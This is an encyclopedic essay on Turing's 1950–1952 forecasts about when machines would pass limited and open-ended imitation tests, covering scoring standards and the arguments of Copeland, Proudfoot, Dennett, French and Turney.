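# Forecasts of when machines will pass limited and open-ended imitation tests

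## What separates a limited imitation test from an open-ended one

In an imitation test, a judge communicating by text tries to tell a machine from a human. Most people know it as the Turing test, after the British mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) wanted to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss. He forecast that within about fifty years a machine would often deceive an average judge in five minutes of questioning. On BBC radio in 1952, he estimated that it would take at least a hundred years for a machine to pass a test with no questions barred. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot recounts that broadcast in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*.

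The two estimates concern different tests, so they do not contradict each other. A limited test restricts the time, the topics or the judges' skill, and typically gives lay judges five minutes. In an open-ended test, the judge has ample time, may ask anything and tries hard to identify the machine.

### Turing's game

Turing began with a guessing game that involves no machine. A man and a woman sit apart from a judge, whom Turing called the interrogator. The judge knows them only as X and Y and has to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the judge, for example by describing a woman's haircut when asked about the length of his hair. The woman tries to help the judge and probably does best by telling the truth. She can insist that she is the woman, but the man can say the same. The players type their answers, ideally over a teleprinter, or pass them through an intermediary,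 so that the judge can't identify them by voice.

A machine then takes the man's part. Turing asked whether the judge would now decide wrongly as often as in the game between the man and the woman, and he replaced "Can machines think?" with that question.

Read literally, Turing's description of the game requires the machine to pass as a woman, and a few commentators read it that way. Proudfoot, in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, accepts the standard reading, that the machine must pass as a human being of either sex. Turing's text supports this, since later in the paper he gives B's part to a man. His biographer Andrew Hodges, in The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook's *The Turing Test, 1950*, thinks the opening game only confuses matters, because a man who wins it has not become a woman, whereas Turing wanted a machine's success to count as intelligence. Modern tests follow the standard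 reading. Copeland (2000), in *The Turing Test*, describes three participants: a computer, a judge and a human foil, the person with whom the judge compares the machine.

Turing chose a typed channel to separate intellectual capacities from physical ones. The candidates may boast of their strength or beauty, but the judge cannot demand a demonstration. His sample questions still cover poetry, arithmetic and chess. When the judge requests a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, the candidate declines, saying it never could write poetry. When asked to add 34957 and 70764, it waits about 30 seconds and answers 105621 instead of the correct 105721. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but he argues later in the paper that a machine programmed for the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, since perfect accuracy would expose it. When given a chess problem, the candidate takes 15 seconds to find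 a mate in one.

Elsewhere in the paper, Turing imagines a judge questioning the supposed author of a sonnet about a single line. The judge asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the candidate replies that it wouldn't scan. The judge suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the candidate objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the judge brings up Christmas and Mr Pickwick, the candidate has to explain that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Each question depends on the previous answer, so a stock of prepared replies would soon run out. This is much closer to what an open-ended test demands than the three separate questions are.

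### The conditions that matter

Proudfoot (2024), in *The Turing Test*, points out that Turing never set or required a duration for the game itself; the judge might play on until confident. The five-minute limit comes from his forecast. Turing's sample conversation about a sonnet runs to about 100 words, which two people typing at 40 words a minute would need two and a half minutes to produce. That would use half the test on one line of a poem, before the judge had turned to the other candidate. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, used five minutes for both conversations together. Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, describe an online game called *Human or Not?* that gives players only two minutes and caps the length of each message.

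An imitation test can be limited to one topic, such as chess. In a 1948 report, Turing described a judge playing chess against either a weak human player or a "paper machine", a chess program that a person works through by hand. He thought the judge might find it quite difficult to tell which was which, and said he had done roughly this experiment himself. A narrow enough test was therefore feasible before a computer was available for it. Proudfoot regards Turing's 1950 game as the same experiment without the restriction on questions.

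It is less clear how completely he removed it. According to IEEE Spectrum, Turing said in the 1952 broadcast that the judge could ask "anything", and that the questions need not really be questions. That is hard to reconcile with Proudfoot's view that his test disallows the trick questions computer scientists use to unmask chatbots, such as a sentence in which only common sense reveals whom a pronoun refers to. Disallowing these questions also matters in practice, because they are among the best ways for a judge to detect a machine. An open-ended test, as defined above, permits them.

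*Judges.* Turing's forecast concerns an "average interrogator", which suggests a lay person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* lists the judge's skill and expertise, the length of questioning, the skill of the human foil and the number of games as variables he left open. The judge's motivation also matters. People sometimes mistook ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot, for something intelligent, but they were not judging a test, whereas a judge in Turing's game knows that one candidate is a machine and is trying to identify it. Researchers call a test adversarial if the judges and the human foils all try to expose the machine, and informed if they also have expert knowledge of how such systems fail.

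In a three-party test, such as Turing's 1950 game, the judge talks to one human and one machine and must choose between them. In a two-party test, the judge talks to a single candidate and decides whether it is human. Turing described a two-party version in the 1952 radio discussion *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, in which a jury questions one hidden candidate at a time and the candidate is sometimes a man. Di Maio and colleagues present the one-to-one format as Turing's original, which fits the 1952 version better than the 1950 one. Turing saw that jurors afraid of being fooled could answer "machine" every time without proper consideration. A three-party test prevents this because the judge has to name one of the two as human.

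The foil's performance also affects the result. A bored foil who answers in monosyllables makes the machine's task easier. Proudfoot notes that an experimenter can make the task easier or harder by varying the foil's age or command of the language.

A persona, the human character a machine adopts, can narrow a test that looks open-ended. The judge can still ask about anything, but ignorance and odd phrasing no longer count as evidence that the entrant is a machine. Turing allowed the machine "all sorts of tricks", which on Proudfoot's account in IEEE Spectrum would include posing as a foreigner with a limited grasp of local culture. The chatbot Eugene Goostman later did much the same by claiming to be a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. With language models, the designer writes a persona prompt, which tells the model what character and style to imitate. According to Di Maio and colleagues, the personas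 in *Human or Not?* had backstories, slang and deliberate imperfections, and some bots would even leave in the middle of a game. The entrant is the model together with its prompt, so forecasters should specify what help "a machine" may have.

### Win rate, accuracy and two pass marks

In a three-party test, the win rate is the share of games in which the judge mistakes the machine for the human. Judges' accuracy is the share in which the judge picks correctly, so the two add up to 100 per cent.

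Suppose that a machine plays 100 three-party games of five minutes each with average judges, and the judges take it for the human in 36 of them. Its win rate is 36 per cent, and the judges' accuracy is 64 per cent. In his 1950 forecast, Turing gave the average judge no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the candidates correctly. The machine meets that mark because its win rate is at least 30 per cent.

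Indistinguishability is a stricter standard, which requires that judges do no better than chance, or 50 per cent in a three-party test. The judges here were right in 64 of 100 games. Random guessing would produce a score that far from 50 in fewer than 1 per cent of 100-game sets, so these judges could tell the difference, though not very dependably. The machine therefore fails this standard, although the same results pass the first one.

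With too few games, it is hard to establish a pass at the looser mark of 70 per cent but easy to claim one at the stricter mark, where judges do no better than chance. If the machine wins 36 of 100 games, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the judges' underlying accuracy runs from about 54 to 73 per cent, so even the pass at 70 per cent is not quite secure. Securing it would take roughly 250 games at the same rate. If the machine won 9 of only 25 games, its rate would still be 36 per cent, but the result would no longer differ significantly from coin-tossing, and an incautious experimenter could announce that judges cannot tell the machine from a human.

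A win rate can also be well above 50 per cent. Jones and Bergen report a win rate of 73 per cent for GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model, when it was given a persona prompt. That satisfies both standards, although judges who are wrong so consistently must be noticing some difference between the candidates and misinterpreting it.

Jack Copeland, in his introduction to a reprint of Turing's paper, argues for a different way of scoring, in which the man–woman game sets the standard. The machine does well if judges misidentify it as often as they misidentify the man. The hypothetical machine with 36 wins would fail if men passed as women in 40 games out of 100, but would succeed if they did so in only 25. Turing gave no figure for this baseline, so no one can apply the standard without also running the man–woman games.

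Two-party tests need more care because overall accuracy can hide differences in how well judges identify humans and machines. If half the candidates are human, a judge who always answers "machine" scores 50 per cent, the same as random guessing, despite being right about every machine and wrong about every human. For *Human or Not?*, Di Maio and colleagues cite 68 per cent correct overall but 60 per cent when the partner was a bot. It is fairer to compare how often judges call the machine human with how often they call real people human.

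Some experiments also let the judge abstain. In a Finnish test, *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), judges could answer "undecided". The researchers subtracted wrong answers from right ones and divided by the total, so a score of zero means chance. If nobody abstains, the invented machine scores 0.28 on that scale, and Turing's 70 per cent mark is 0.40.

### Scoring a forecast

Suppose someone forecasts that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2030. The invented machine would make this true for anyone who takes passing to mean meeting the 70 per cent mark, and false for anyone who takes it to mean being indistinguishable from a human. If the judges had two hours, or were specialists, the same machine's win rate might fall to almost nothing. Both sides can claim the result unless the forecast or bet has resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide whether it has come true.

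Turing's 1950 forecast is more specific than most because it sets a five-minute limit and a percentage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rightly notes that these settings belong to that forecast and that the test itself can be run with others. But Turing did not say who counts as an average judge, how many games are enough, what sort of person the machine should compete against, or whether the five minutes cover one candidate or both. These gaps mattered in 2014, when some people declared the test passed after Eugene Goostman fooled 33 per cent of its judges. The encyclopedia objects that so small a trial could not establish how an average judge would do.

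Turing's recorded statements establish what he predicted and under which conditions, which later retellings often blur. The arguments for a much later date on the open-ended test identify questions that a machine should fail, and experimenters can try those questions out. Prize contests provide dated trials under published rules. They are good evidence of failure, but their successes have mostly depended on a handful of judges. A public wager between Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor is useful mainly for its resolution criteria, because two people who disagreed had to settle in advance what would count. Forecasting platforms and expert panels record how opinion has changed, but that opinion may be wrong. Only controlled experiments can settle a forecast outright, and only if their conditions match the forecast's. A five-minute trial with lay judges bears directly on Turing's 1950 prediction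 but has little bearing on his hundred-year forecast for the open-ended test.

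## What Turing predicted in 1950, 1951 and 1952

Turing made another forecast between these two, in a BBC radio talk in May 1951. He again named the end of the century, but gave neither a time limit nor a percentage. *The Essential Turing* (Copeland, 2004) prints the scripts of both the 1951 talk and the 1952 discussion. Together with the 1950 paper, they make the contrast between fifty years and a hundred less clear than it first appears.

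### The terms of the 1950 forecast

Turing opened his replies to critics by stating his belief that in about fifty years it would be possible to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ to play the imitation game rather well. He expected that an average judge would have at most a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning.

Turing predicted that such a program would be possible, which is a weaker claim than predicting that someone would have written it. Earlier in the paper, he explained that he didn't try the experiment on existing computers because he was asking whether any imaginable computer would do well. The absence of a successful machine in 2000 would therefore not strictly refute him, since the right program might have been possible even if nobody had found it. However, anyone scoring the forecast has little evidence besides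 the machines that people have built.

Turing defined storage capacity as the base-two logarithm of the number of states a machine can be in, so his figure of 10⁹ means 10⁹ binary digits, or 125 megabytes. The Manchester computer he was using in 1950 held about 165,000 digits, roughly a six-thousandth of that. Hodges (2008), in *Alan Turing and the Turing Test*, notes that personal computers now far surpass Turing's figure. Jim Gray, in *What Next* (1999), called Turing's forecast of the technology "astonishingly accurate, if a little pessimistic", and his forecast of machine intelligence optimistic. It is more natural to read 10⁹ as Turing's estimate of what would be enough than as an upper limit, though a strict reader could refuse to count a success by a much larger machine.

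Turing also predicted that by the end of the century, usage and educated opinion would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. This forecast is about what people say, so checking it would take something like an opinion survey rather than an imitation test. On the paper's first page, Turing had dismissed such a survey as an absurd way to find out whether machines can think.

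Turing called these beliefs conjectures and admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for them. He wrote that the only really satisfactory support would come from waiting for the end of the century and then doing the experiment. His friend Robin Gandy, quoted in Copeland's introduction to Turing's paper, thought Turing intended the paper less as a penetrating contribution to philosophy than as propaganda. Turing wanted people to take intelligent machinery seriously, which is some reason to suspect that he chose a bold date.

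### Where the 10⁹ digits came from

Turing reasoned from estimates of the brain's storage capacity, which ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. He leaned towards the lower values and believed that higher types of thinking used only a very small fraction of the capacity, while most of the rest probably held visual impressions. He would therefore be surprised if playing the imitation game satisfactorily needed more than 10⁹ digits, "at any rate against a blind man". For comparison, he put the capacity of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*'s eleventh edition at 2 × 10⁹.

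The forecast itself does not specify that the human competitor is blind. A sighted competitor can draw on a lifetime of remembered scenes, and a machine without a comparable store might give itself away when a judge asked about them. Turing was evidently less sure that 10⁹ digits would be enough against a sighted competitor.

Turing did not expect hardware to be the main difficulty. Even a thousand digits of storage had been very rare until fairly recently, but he considered 10⁷ digits practicable with the techniques of 1950. Engineers would then have to increase storage another hundredfold. He thought the machines probably didn't need to be faster, since their parts already worked about a thousand times faster than the nerve cells they corresponded to.

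That left the programming. Turing produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and he calculated that about sixty people working steadily for the fifty years might finish the job, "if nothing went into the waste-paper basket". The sum is:

1,000 digits a day × 365 days × 50 years × 60 workers ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹ digits

To reach that total, the sixty workers would have to work every day of the year. At 300 days a year they would write 9 × 10⁸ digits, which is still close enough for an estimate of this kind.

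Turing took the fifty years as given and calculated how many workers he would need. One worker writes about 18 million digits in that time, so 10⁹ digits would require about 55 workers. For a thirty-year deadline, the same method gives about ninety. He doesn't derive the fifty years anywhere in the paper. It seems to be a judgement about how long the research would take, perhaps rounded to the end of the century.

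The calculation also leaves out the work of discovering what to write. Turing wanted a quicker method, and suggested instead programming something like a child's mind and then educating it. If a child's brain contained little mechanism and plenty of blank paper, as he hoped, the initial program might be fairly easy to write. The project's length would then depend on how many designs the experimenters had to try before they found one that learned well. Turing had little evidence about that. He had taught one such machine a few things, but he considered his teaching method too unorthodox to call the experiment a real success.

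### The 1951 talk

The BBC first broadcast Turing's talk *Can Digital Computers Think?* on 15 May 1951 and repeated it on 3 July. Turing argued that a digital computer with enough storage and speed could imitate any machine whose behaviour can be predicted by calculation. If the brain is such a machine, he reasoned, a suitably programmed computer could behave like a brain. Nobody yet knew how to write such a program. Turing compared the task to writing a treatise on family life on Mars while on a desert island, without the paper or any idea what to write, but he was inclined to believe that someone would find out how to do it.

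In the script that Copeland prints, Turing then predicted that at the end of the century it would probably be possible to program a machine to answer questions so that it would be "extremely difficult to guess" whether a man or the machine was answering. He imagined something like a viva voce, an oral examination, but with typed questions and answers. He added that this was only his opinion and that there was plenty of room for others.

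The 1951 prediction has the same date as the 1950 one but omits the five-minute limit, the average judge and the 70 per cent figure. Turing compared the new test to an oral examination, or viva voce. In the 1950 paper he had described a viva as the imitation game without the human competitor, so the 1951 version is probably a two-party test. He had also written that examiners use a viva to find out whether someone really understands a subject or has learnt it parrot fashion. His example was a conversation about a line in a sonnet, which is much more searching than five minutes with an average judge. However, a viva usually keeps to one subject, and Turing did not say whether his would.

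The level of success also looks higher. A judge who is right 70 per cent of the time does clearly better than chance, and few people would call that judge's task extremely difficult. Turing's words fit indistinguishability, or something close to it, better than they fit the 70 per cent mark.

Turing's prediction in the 1951 radio talk may just be a loose summary of the one in his 1950 paper. Hodges describes the talk as basically a version of the paper for a popular audience, and Turing could have left out the figures because they would have been tedious on the radio. If so, he told the public that by 2000 it would be extremely difficult to tell a machine from a man, but meant only what he had written the year before. The belief that he predicted a pass by 2000 would then come partly from his own wording.

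Turing also said in the talk that if machines ever came to think more intelligently than people, it would almost certainly happen within the next millennium. He was discussing the danger that machines might humble or supersede the human species, so this estimate has no bearing on when a machine might pass for a man in conversation.

### The 1952 discussion

The BBC recorded *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* on 10 January 1952. According to IEEE Spectrum, about 100,000 people heard it on the Third Programme on 14 January. The BBC broadcast it again on 23 January. Richard Braithwaite, a Cambridge philosopher of science, led the discussion among Turing, Max Newman and Geoffrey Jefferson. Newman, a mathematician, had brought Turing to Manchester's Computing Machine Laboratory. Jefferson, a neurosurgeon who had recently retired from his chair at Manchester, had attacked the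 idea of thinking machines in a 1949 lecture, and Turing had answered him in the 1950 paper.

In Turing's jury version of the test, the machine would have to fool "a considerable proportion" of the jurors, who should not be experts on machines. He was careful not to say whether any machine could do it. Newman suggested that it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance "with no questions barred". In the script that Copeland prints, Turing replied, "Oh yes, at least 100 years, I should say."

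Nobody asked Turing how he had arrived at the figure, and the conversation moved on to what existing machines could do. None of the other three speakers offered a date, but each described obstacles.

Newman accepted that a machine could learn in a modest way. He explained how the Manchester computer could try random moves in a chess problem until it found the solution, then alter its own instructions so that it played that move immediately the next time. But he complained that too much of the argument was about hypothetical machines. A routine that analysed the whole game of chess would take only an hour or two to write, he said, but it would run for thousands of millions of years, and engineers were unlikely ever to make machines more than a thousand or two times faster. He was more interested in whether a machine could solve a mathematical problem for which no method was known. If it could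 imitate a mathematician's "sudden pounce on an idea", he believed everyone would agree that it had begun to think. A machine would not have to pretend to be human to pass this test of thinking, which Copeland suggests calling Newman's test.

Jefferson gave the most direct warning about dates. He said that people since Descartes had claimed an artificial replica of man was only a few years away, "perhaps 3 or 4 or maybe 50", and that the speakers would be wrong to suggest it was easy. This is a fair criticism of Turing's fifty-year forecast, whether or not Jefferson had it in mind. He thought that hunger, fatigue, sex and worry about taxes shaped human thinking and that machines had nothing equivalent. He wanted to see a machine reject a problem because it was offended by it. He also said the brain had 10 to 15 thousand million cells. Turing had just given the computer's capacity as half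 a million digits, so Jefferson reckoned that matching the brain would take at least 20,000 such machines, and he doubted that size alone would be enough. Turing replied that size really was what mattered in this case.

Braithwaite said that people learn from experience in general because their appetites direct their attention to one feature of the world or another. He thought a machine might need something like appetites, and perhaps an emotional apparatus as well. Turing expected teaching to produce some emotional effects as a by-product, recognisable as variations on human ones but distinctly different. The machine would therefore have to do "quite a bit of acting" in one of his imitation tests, though the resemblance might already be impressive in a less strict comparison. This is the closest he came in the discussion to giving a reason for the hundred years, since it implies that a machine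 could be intelligent long before it could hide from a determined judge that its intelligence was not human.

### Whether the 1950 figures are the test itself

Copeland objects that people often misquote Turing as predicting artificial intelligence indistinguishable from human intelligence by the turn of the century. Some writers even reverse the percentage and have him predict that computers will deceive the judge 70 per cent of the time. Proudfoot, in IEEE Spectrum, calls it a myth that Turing predicted a machine would pass around 2000, and quotes his reply to Newman as evidence. Both regard the five minutes and the 70 per cent as an estimate of how far research would have got by 2000, not as a standard for passing. Copeland takes that standard from the man–woman game.

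Many other accounts treat the figures in Turing's prediction as the criterion for passing the test. Proudfoot acknowledges in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science that several read the prediction as rules for scoring the game. Gray's *What Next*, for example, defines the Turing test as building a system that wins the imitation game at least 30 per cent of the time. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) attributes to Turing the prediction that a learning machine would "pass the test" at the end of the century.

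The wording of the forecast favours Copeland and Proudfoot. Turing wrote that computers would play "so well that" the judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. He was predicting how well computers would play by a certain date, and he did not say that a machine which played that well would have passed. When he stated a condition for passing in 1952, he mentioned neither figure.

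Gray writes that, in practice, the judge in the man–woman game seems to be right about 70 per cent of the time, which could connect the two readings. If so, a machine that wins 30 per cent of its games does as well as the man, and the 1950 forecast counts as predicting a pass by Copeland's standard, at least for five-minute games. But Turing gave no such figure for the man–woman game, so Gray's figure can't show what Turing meant.

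Turing's estimate of storage is a more serious difficulty for Copeland and Proudfoot. He used the figure of 10⁹ digits twice in the paper. In the forecast, it is the capacity of the machine that will hold the average judge to 70 per cent. In the passage about the brain, it is the most he thinks "satisfactory playing of the imitation game" should require. His sixty workers then spend "the fifty years" programming machines to play the game. So he seems to have thought of the machine of 2000 as a satisfactory player, and one form of his main question was whether a computer could play satisfactorily. This suggests that he expected more than a halfway stage by 2000, though it does not make 70 per cent the definition of a pass.

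Other papers question whether Turing had a fixed criterion at all. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024) lists the forecast as one of a series of questions and conditions he proposed, beginning with "Can machines think?". *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) argues that he varied the conditions on purpose, to illustrate the idea that a computer can imitate anything, and never meant to define an experimental protocol. That may well be right about his purpose in Turing's paper as a whole, but his forecast did specify a time, a type of judge and a percentage. Anyone who wants to run the test has to choose a criterion, and *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) adopts Copeland's method of scoring.

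Copeland and Proudfoot are right that the figures are part of a forecast, but their further claim that Turing never predicted a pass by 2000 is too strong. The best evidence against it is Turing's 1951 forecast, which neither of them addresses in these arguments. Copeland compares the 1950 and 1952 predictions, and Proudfoot relies on the 1952 prediction.

### Whether Turing grew more cautious

| | 1950 paper | 1951 talk | 1952 discussion |
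|---|---|---|---|
| Date | in about fifty years | end of the century | at least 100 years away |
| Judge | average | unspecified | jury without expertise in machines, perhaps with Newman's questions |
| Format | three-party | probably two-party | two-party |
| Time | five minutes | unspecified | unspecified |
| Level of success | judge right at most 70 per cent of the time | "extremely difficult to guess" | machine stands "any chance" |

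The 1950 and 1952 forecasts are compatible, but only if Newman had a harder match in mind than the five-minute game of 1950. A machine that wins 30 per cent of its games surely stands some chance, so if Newman had meant the same game, Turing's two forecasts would contradict each other by half a century. The phrase "no questions barred" doesn't explain the difference, because Turing hadn't barred any questions in 1950 either. Nor did he ask for more success in 1952. Newman's remark does suggest a harder match, since he proposed to write some of the questions himself, and few people knew more about what computers could and couldn't do. Turing's own rules kept such experts off the jury. The test Turing had just described also had no five-minute limit.

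The 1951 forecast is harder to reconcile with the 1952 one. In May 1951 Turing thought it would probably be possible by 2000 to make a machine that was extremely difficult to distinguish from a man in something like an oral examination. Eight months later he thought a machine would need at least a century to stand any chance. In the 1951 talk he did not limit the examination to a single subject or to an examiner less formidable than Newman, which might have explained the difference. Either he was speaking loosely on one occasion or he had changed his mind.

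There is some evidence that Turing had become more pessimistic by 1952. In the 1950 paper he thought that machines probably needed no more speed, and in the 1951 talk that they might well have enough already. In the 1952 discussion, he told Newman that the time factor was the one question that would "involve all the real technical difficulty", though he added that the difficulties might not be as bad as they seemed, since brains do the job in a reasonable time. He also reported that a machine he had been teaching learned very slowly and needed a great deal of intervention before it produced any results. Either the time factor or the slow learning could have led him to a later date, although he didn't connect either with his forecast of a hundred years.

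Hodges sees a broader retreat, concluding that Turing's dogmatism about machine intelligence seems to have peaked in 1950. He points out that in the 1951 talk, unlike in the 1950 paper, Turing acknowledged that his argument assumes the brain's behaviour can be predicted by calculation, and that the physicist Arthur Eddington had held that quantum mechanics rules this out even in theory. In 1954, Turing wrote that interpreting mathematical axioms takes "common sense", and this time did not claim that a machine could show it as well as a person. But these doubts concern whether a computer can imitate a brain at all, not how long it would take, and Turing still gave the end of the century as his date in the 1951 talk.

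That is also a reason to give less weight to a remark by the BBC producer Archibald Clow, quoted in IEEE Spectrum. After meeting Turing in 1950, Clow suspected that an unfavourable reaction to the paper was making Turing "excessively cautious" about discussing it. If so, he was no longer so cautious by the following May. Turing also did not raise his estimate of the storage required. In the 1951 talk, he said that imitating a brain would probably need a machine at least a hundred times as large as the Manchester computer. Even using the half a million digits he gave for that computer in 1952, a hundred times its size is 5 × 10⁷ digits, well below the 10⁹ in the paper.

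So Turing's forecasts did not move steadily towards later dates. If he changed his estimate, he did so between May 1951 and January 1952, and no surviving statement of his explains why. It seems more likely that he worded the 1951 forecast loosely for a general audience and that in 1952 he was answering a question about a much harder match. The evidence for this explanation is thin because it depends on a single remark by Newman.

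### How much the 1952 reply can bear

Turing's reply was scripted, and he had a chance to reconsider the figure beforehand. According to IEEE Spectrum, all four speakers read from prepared scripts, as was normal at the time, and each had revised his own before the broadcast, Turing most of all.

The exact wording is less certain, and no recording survives. Copeland took his text from a typescript among Turing's papers at King's College, Cambridge, which carries a note that nobody had checked it against the script as broadcast. The BBC's archive holds the final version, which evidently differs in places. For example, IEEE Spectrum quotes Turing as saying that an analogy can "ring the bell" in the brain, but those words do not occur in Copeland's text. Proudfoot, who studied the radio scripts, also gives "at least 100 years", so that phrase probably survived the revisions.

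Turing's 1952 reply gives only a lower bound. It would be consistent with a machine first standing a chance in 2500, and only a success before 2052 could prove it wrong. Turing gave no argument for the number, and "I should say" suggests a rough impression. The reply is good evidence that he considered an unrestricted match far harder than the five-minute game, but weak evidence of how much harder, and it cannot show what he had meant in 1950 or 1951.

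Copeland restates Turing's reply more exactly, as a forecast that it will be at least a century before judges mistake the computer for the human as often as they mistake the man for the woman, with no questions barred in either game. This makes the forecast easier to score, but it replaces Newman's "any chance" with a full pass, measured by a standard that nobody mentioned in the discussion. Suppose that before 2052 a machine wins one game in five against determined judges with unlimited time, and that men pass as women in two games out of five. The machine would have stood a chance, so the forecast would be false in Newman's terms, which Turing accepted, but still open in Copeland's.

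## Arguments that the open-ended test would be passed much later

Turing gave no reason for his estimate of a hundred years. Philosophers and computer scientists have since given several reasons why a test with no questions barred should be much harder than a five-minute test with an average judge. Some of their arguments imply only that a machine will pass later, while others imply that no machine will ever pass.

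### Dennett on asking about anything

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett thought people badly underestimated how hard the unrestricted test is. In his 1985 essay "Can Machines Think?", he argued that a judge who may ask anything can sample an enormous body of knowledge with a few questions. His main analogy, which Firschein (1986) passed on to an early AI newsgroup in *Turing Tests*, is a quick test of whether a city is great. A city passes if, on a day chosen at random, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat a particular French fish dish for lunch. None of these things makes a city great, but a city that offers them all on any given day almost certainly has a great deal else.

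A typed question can work the same way. In "The committee denied the group a parade permit because they advocated violence," "they" means the group, but if "advocated" is changed to "feared," it means the committee. The grammar is identical, so a candidate has to know something about committees and parades to tell who "they" are. A judge can ask about thousands of such situations, and a programmer can't predict which.

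Dennett admitted that the probe can be cheated. A small town could pass by hiring some musicians, a team and a chef, and renting a cheap Rembrandt, but only if it knew the requirements in advance. This is why Dennett objected so strongly to restricting the questions. A programmer who knows the topic can prepare for that topic alone. PARRY, a 1970s program that imitated a paranoid patient, did well when psychiatrists interviewed it by teletype, but a psychiatric interview covers few topics, and a paranoid patient can plausibly give evasive answers. In his foreword to *Parsing the Turing Test* (Epstein, 2008), Dennett described the version used in the Loebner Prize contests as "truncated, dumbed down".

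If Dennett is right, passing a restricted test is poor evidence that a machine will soon pass the open-ended one. He thought it unlikely that any computer would ever pass the open-ended test, but his argument supports only a later date. It shows that a machine would need vast general knowledge and the ability to use it, which doesn't mean that a machine can't acquire them. The two claims were easy to confuse when programmers had to enter facts by hand, since nobody could imagine finishing the job. A machine that learns from a large collection of text learns about committees, parades and many other subjects together, so its success on one topic no longer suggests that someone prepared it for that topic alone.

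The quick probe also works only if the judge uses it. A judge who talks only about the weather and weekend plans tests very little of what the machine can do, even if the rules allow anything.

### French on what a machine would have to live through

French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, agreed that a machine that passed would be intelligent, but thought the test demanded much more than intelligence. He imagined an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there fail to define flight, so they agree to certify a machine as flying only if they can't tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Jet planes, bats and hummingbirds all fail this test. French thought Turing's test similarly detects intelligence "as practiced by a human being".

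He based this on what he called subcognitive questions, which reveal the unconscious associations between a person's concepts. The judge asks these questions of a sample of people from the same culture as the human candidate. She then asks both candidates the same questions and picks as human the one whose answers are closer to the sample's average. She might, for example, time how fast they recognise words, since people recognise "butter" sooner if they have just seen "bread".

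French expected critics to call that unfair, so he added questions that look ordinary. On a scale of 0 to 10, how plausible is "Flugblogs" as the name of a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear? How good are dry leaves as hiding places, or grand pianos as wheelbarrows? People answer from the sound of "ugly" and "cuddly", or from memories of autumn. No dictionary lists the invented names, and no definition of dry leaves mentions children hiding in them. French thought that 50 to 100 questions of this kind would almost certainly identify the human. He also argued that banning them would mean banning questions about jokes, poetry and analogies, which any serious test of intelligence would need.

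Ten years later, French (2000) claimed in *Peeking behind the screen* that a judge who asked enough questions would always unmask a computer that had not lived a human life. He added questions about the body, such as what happens when you press your palms together, fold down the two middle fingers until their knuckles touch, and try to part the other fingertips pair by pair. The ring fingers won't separate. A person learns this by trying it, but a machine would need a detailed theory of the human hand. Mitchell Kapor later used a related argument from embodiment in his bet against Ray Kurzweil.

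This argument implies that a computer without a body or a human history will never pass the open-ended test. It does not rule out every machine, because French accepted that someone could in theory build one that falls off bicycles and tastes strawberries. He assumed that nobody would do so in the foreseeable future, so the argument implies only that machines in general will not pass soon.

French's judge is much better prepared than anyone on Turing's jury, and many people would fail her test. French conceded that it would reject intelligent people from other cultures or with certain disabilities, but replied that the judge's only aim is to expose the computer.

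Her rule for choosing between the candidates has a more serious flaw, because individual people differ from the average. If a typical person's ratings are two points away from the average, and a machine has learned to predict the average to within one point, the machine's answers will be closer to it than the human's. By French's rule, the judge would then take the machine for the human. She could instead look for answers that are suspiciously typical, but she would need to know how much people vary as well as what they say on average. French didn't consider this problem, since he saw no way for a machine to estimate the averages across an endless supply of new questions.

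### Learning from what people have written

Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, proposed a way for a program to answer such questions. His program estimated how strongly words are associated by counting how often they appear near one another in about 350 million English web pages. To rate "Flugly" as a name for an actress, an accountant or a bear, he searched for words beginning with "Flu" close to "actress", "accountant" or "bear", then divided the number of matching pages by the total number of pages on that subject. He fixed each formula in advance and allowed himself one attempt.

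The program found 421 matches in 508,833 pages about teddy bears, 4 in 21,682 about accountants and films, and 1 in 12,216 about glamorous actresses. Scaled to run from 1 to 10, these results gave the teddy bear a 10, the accountant a 2 and the actress a 1, which is the order French had suggested. Many of the teddy bears were presumably called Fluffy. French had said that "Flugly" suits a teddy bear partly because it calls "fluffy" to mind, so the program may have found the right association without any physical experience of teddy bears.

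Some of the other evidence was very thin. The only match for "actress" came from a page about an advertising campaign by the National Fluid Milk Processors Promotion Board. The program rated the smell of a wet bath towel at 5, its default, because only three pages mentioned one and none of them called it nice or bad. Turney compared the ratings with an informal survey, and he translated the questions into searches himself. French replied that the method failed even on other simple questions, because counting neighbouring words misses how they are related, and that a clever judge would unmask the machine anyway. French seems right about Turney's program. But he had claimed that virtually the only way a machine could get these associations was by living as people do, and Turney gave some reason to doubt that.

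By the time of *Dusting Off the Turing Test* (2012), French had changed his position, at least in part. He described a house where cameras and microphones had recorded about 85 per cent of a child's waking life up to the age of three. He asked whether it was so far-fetched that a machine with a complete record of everything a person had seen and heard might build a network of associations similar enough to the person's to pass. He also remarked that the result of the finger experiment, which he had published himself in 2000, was probably already on the internet.

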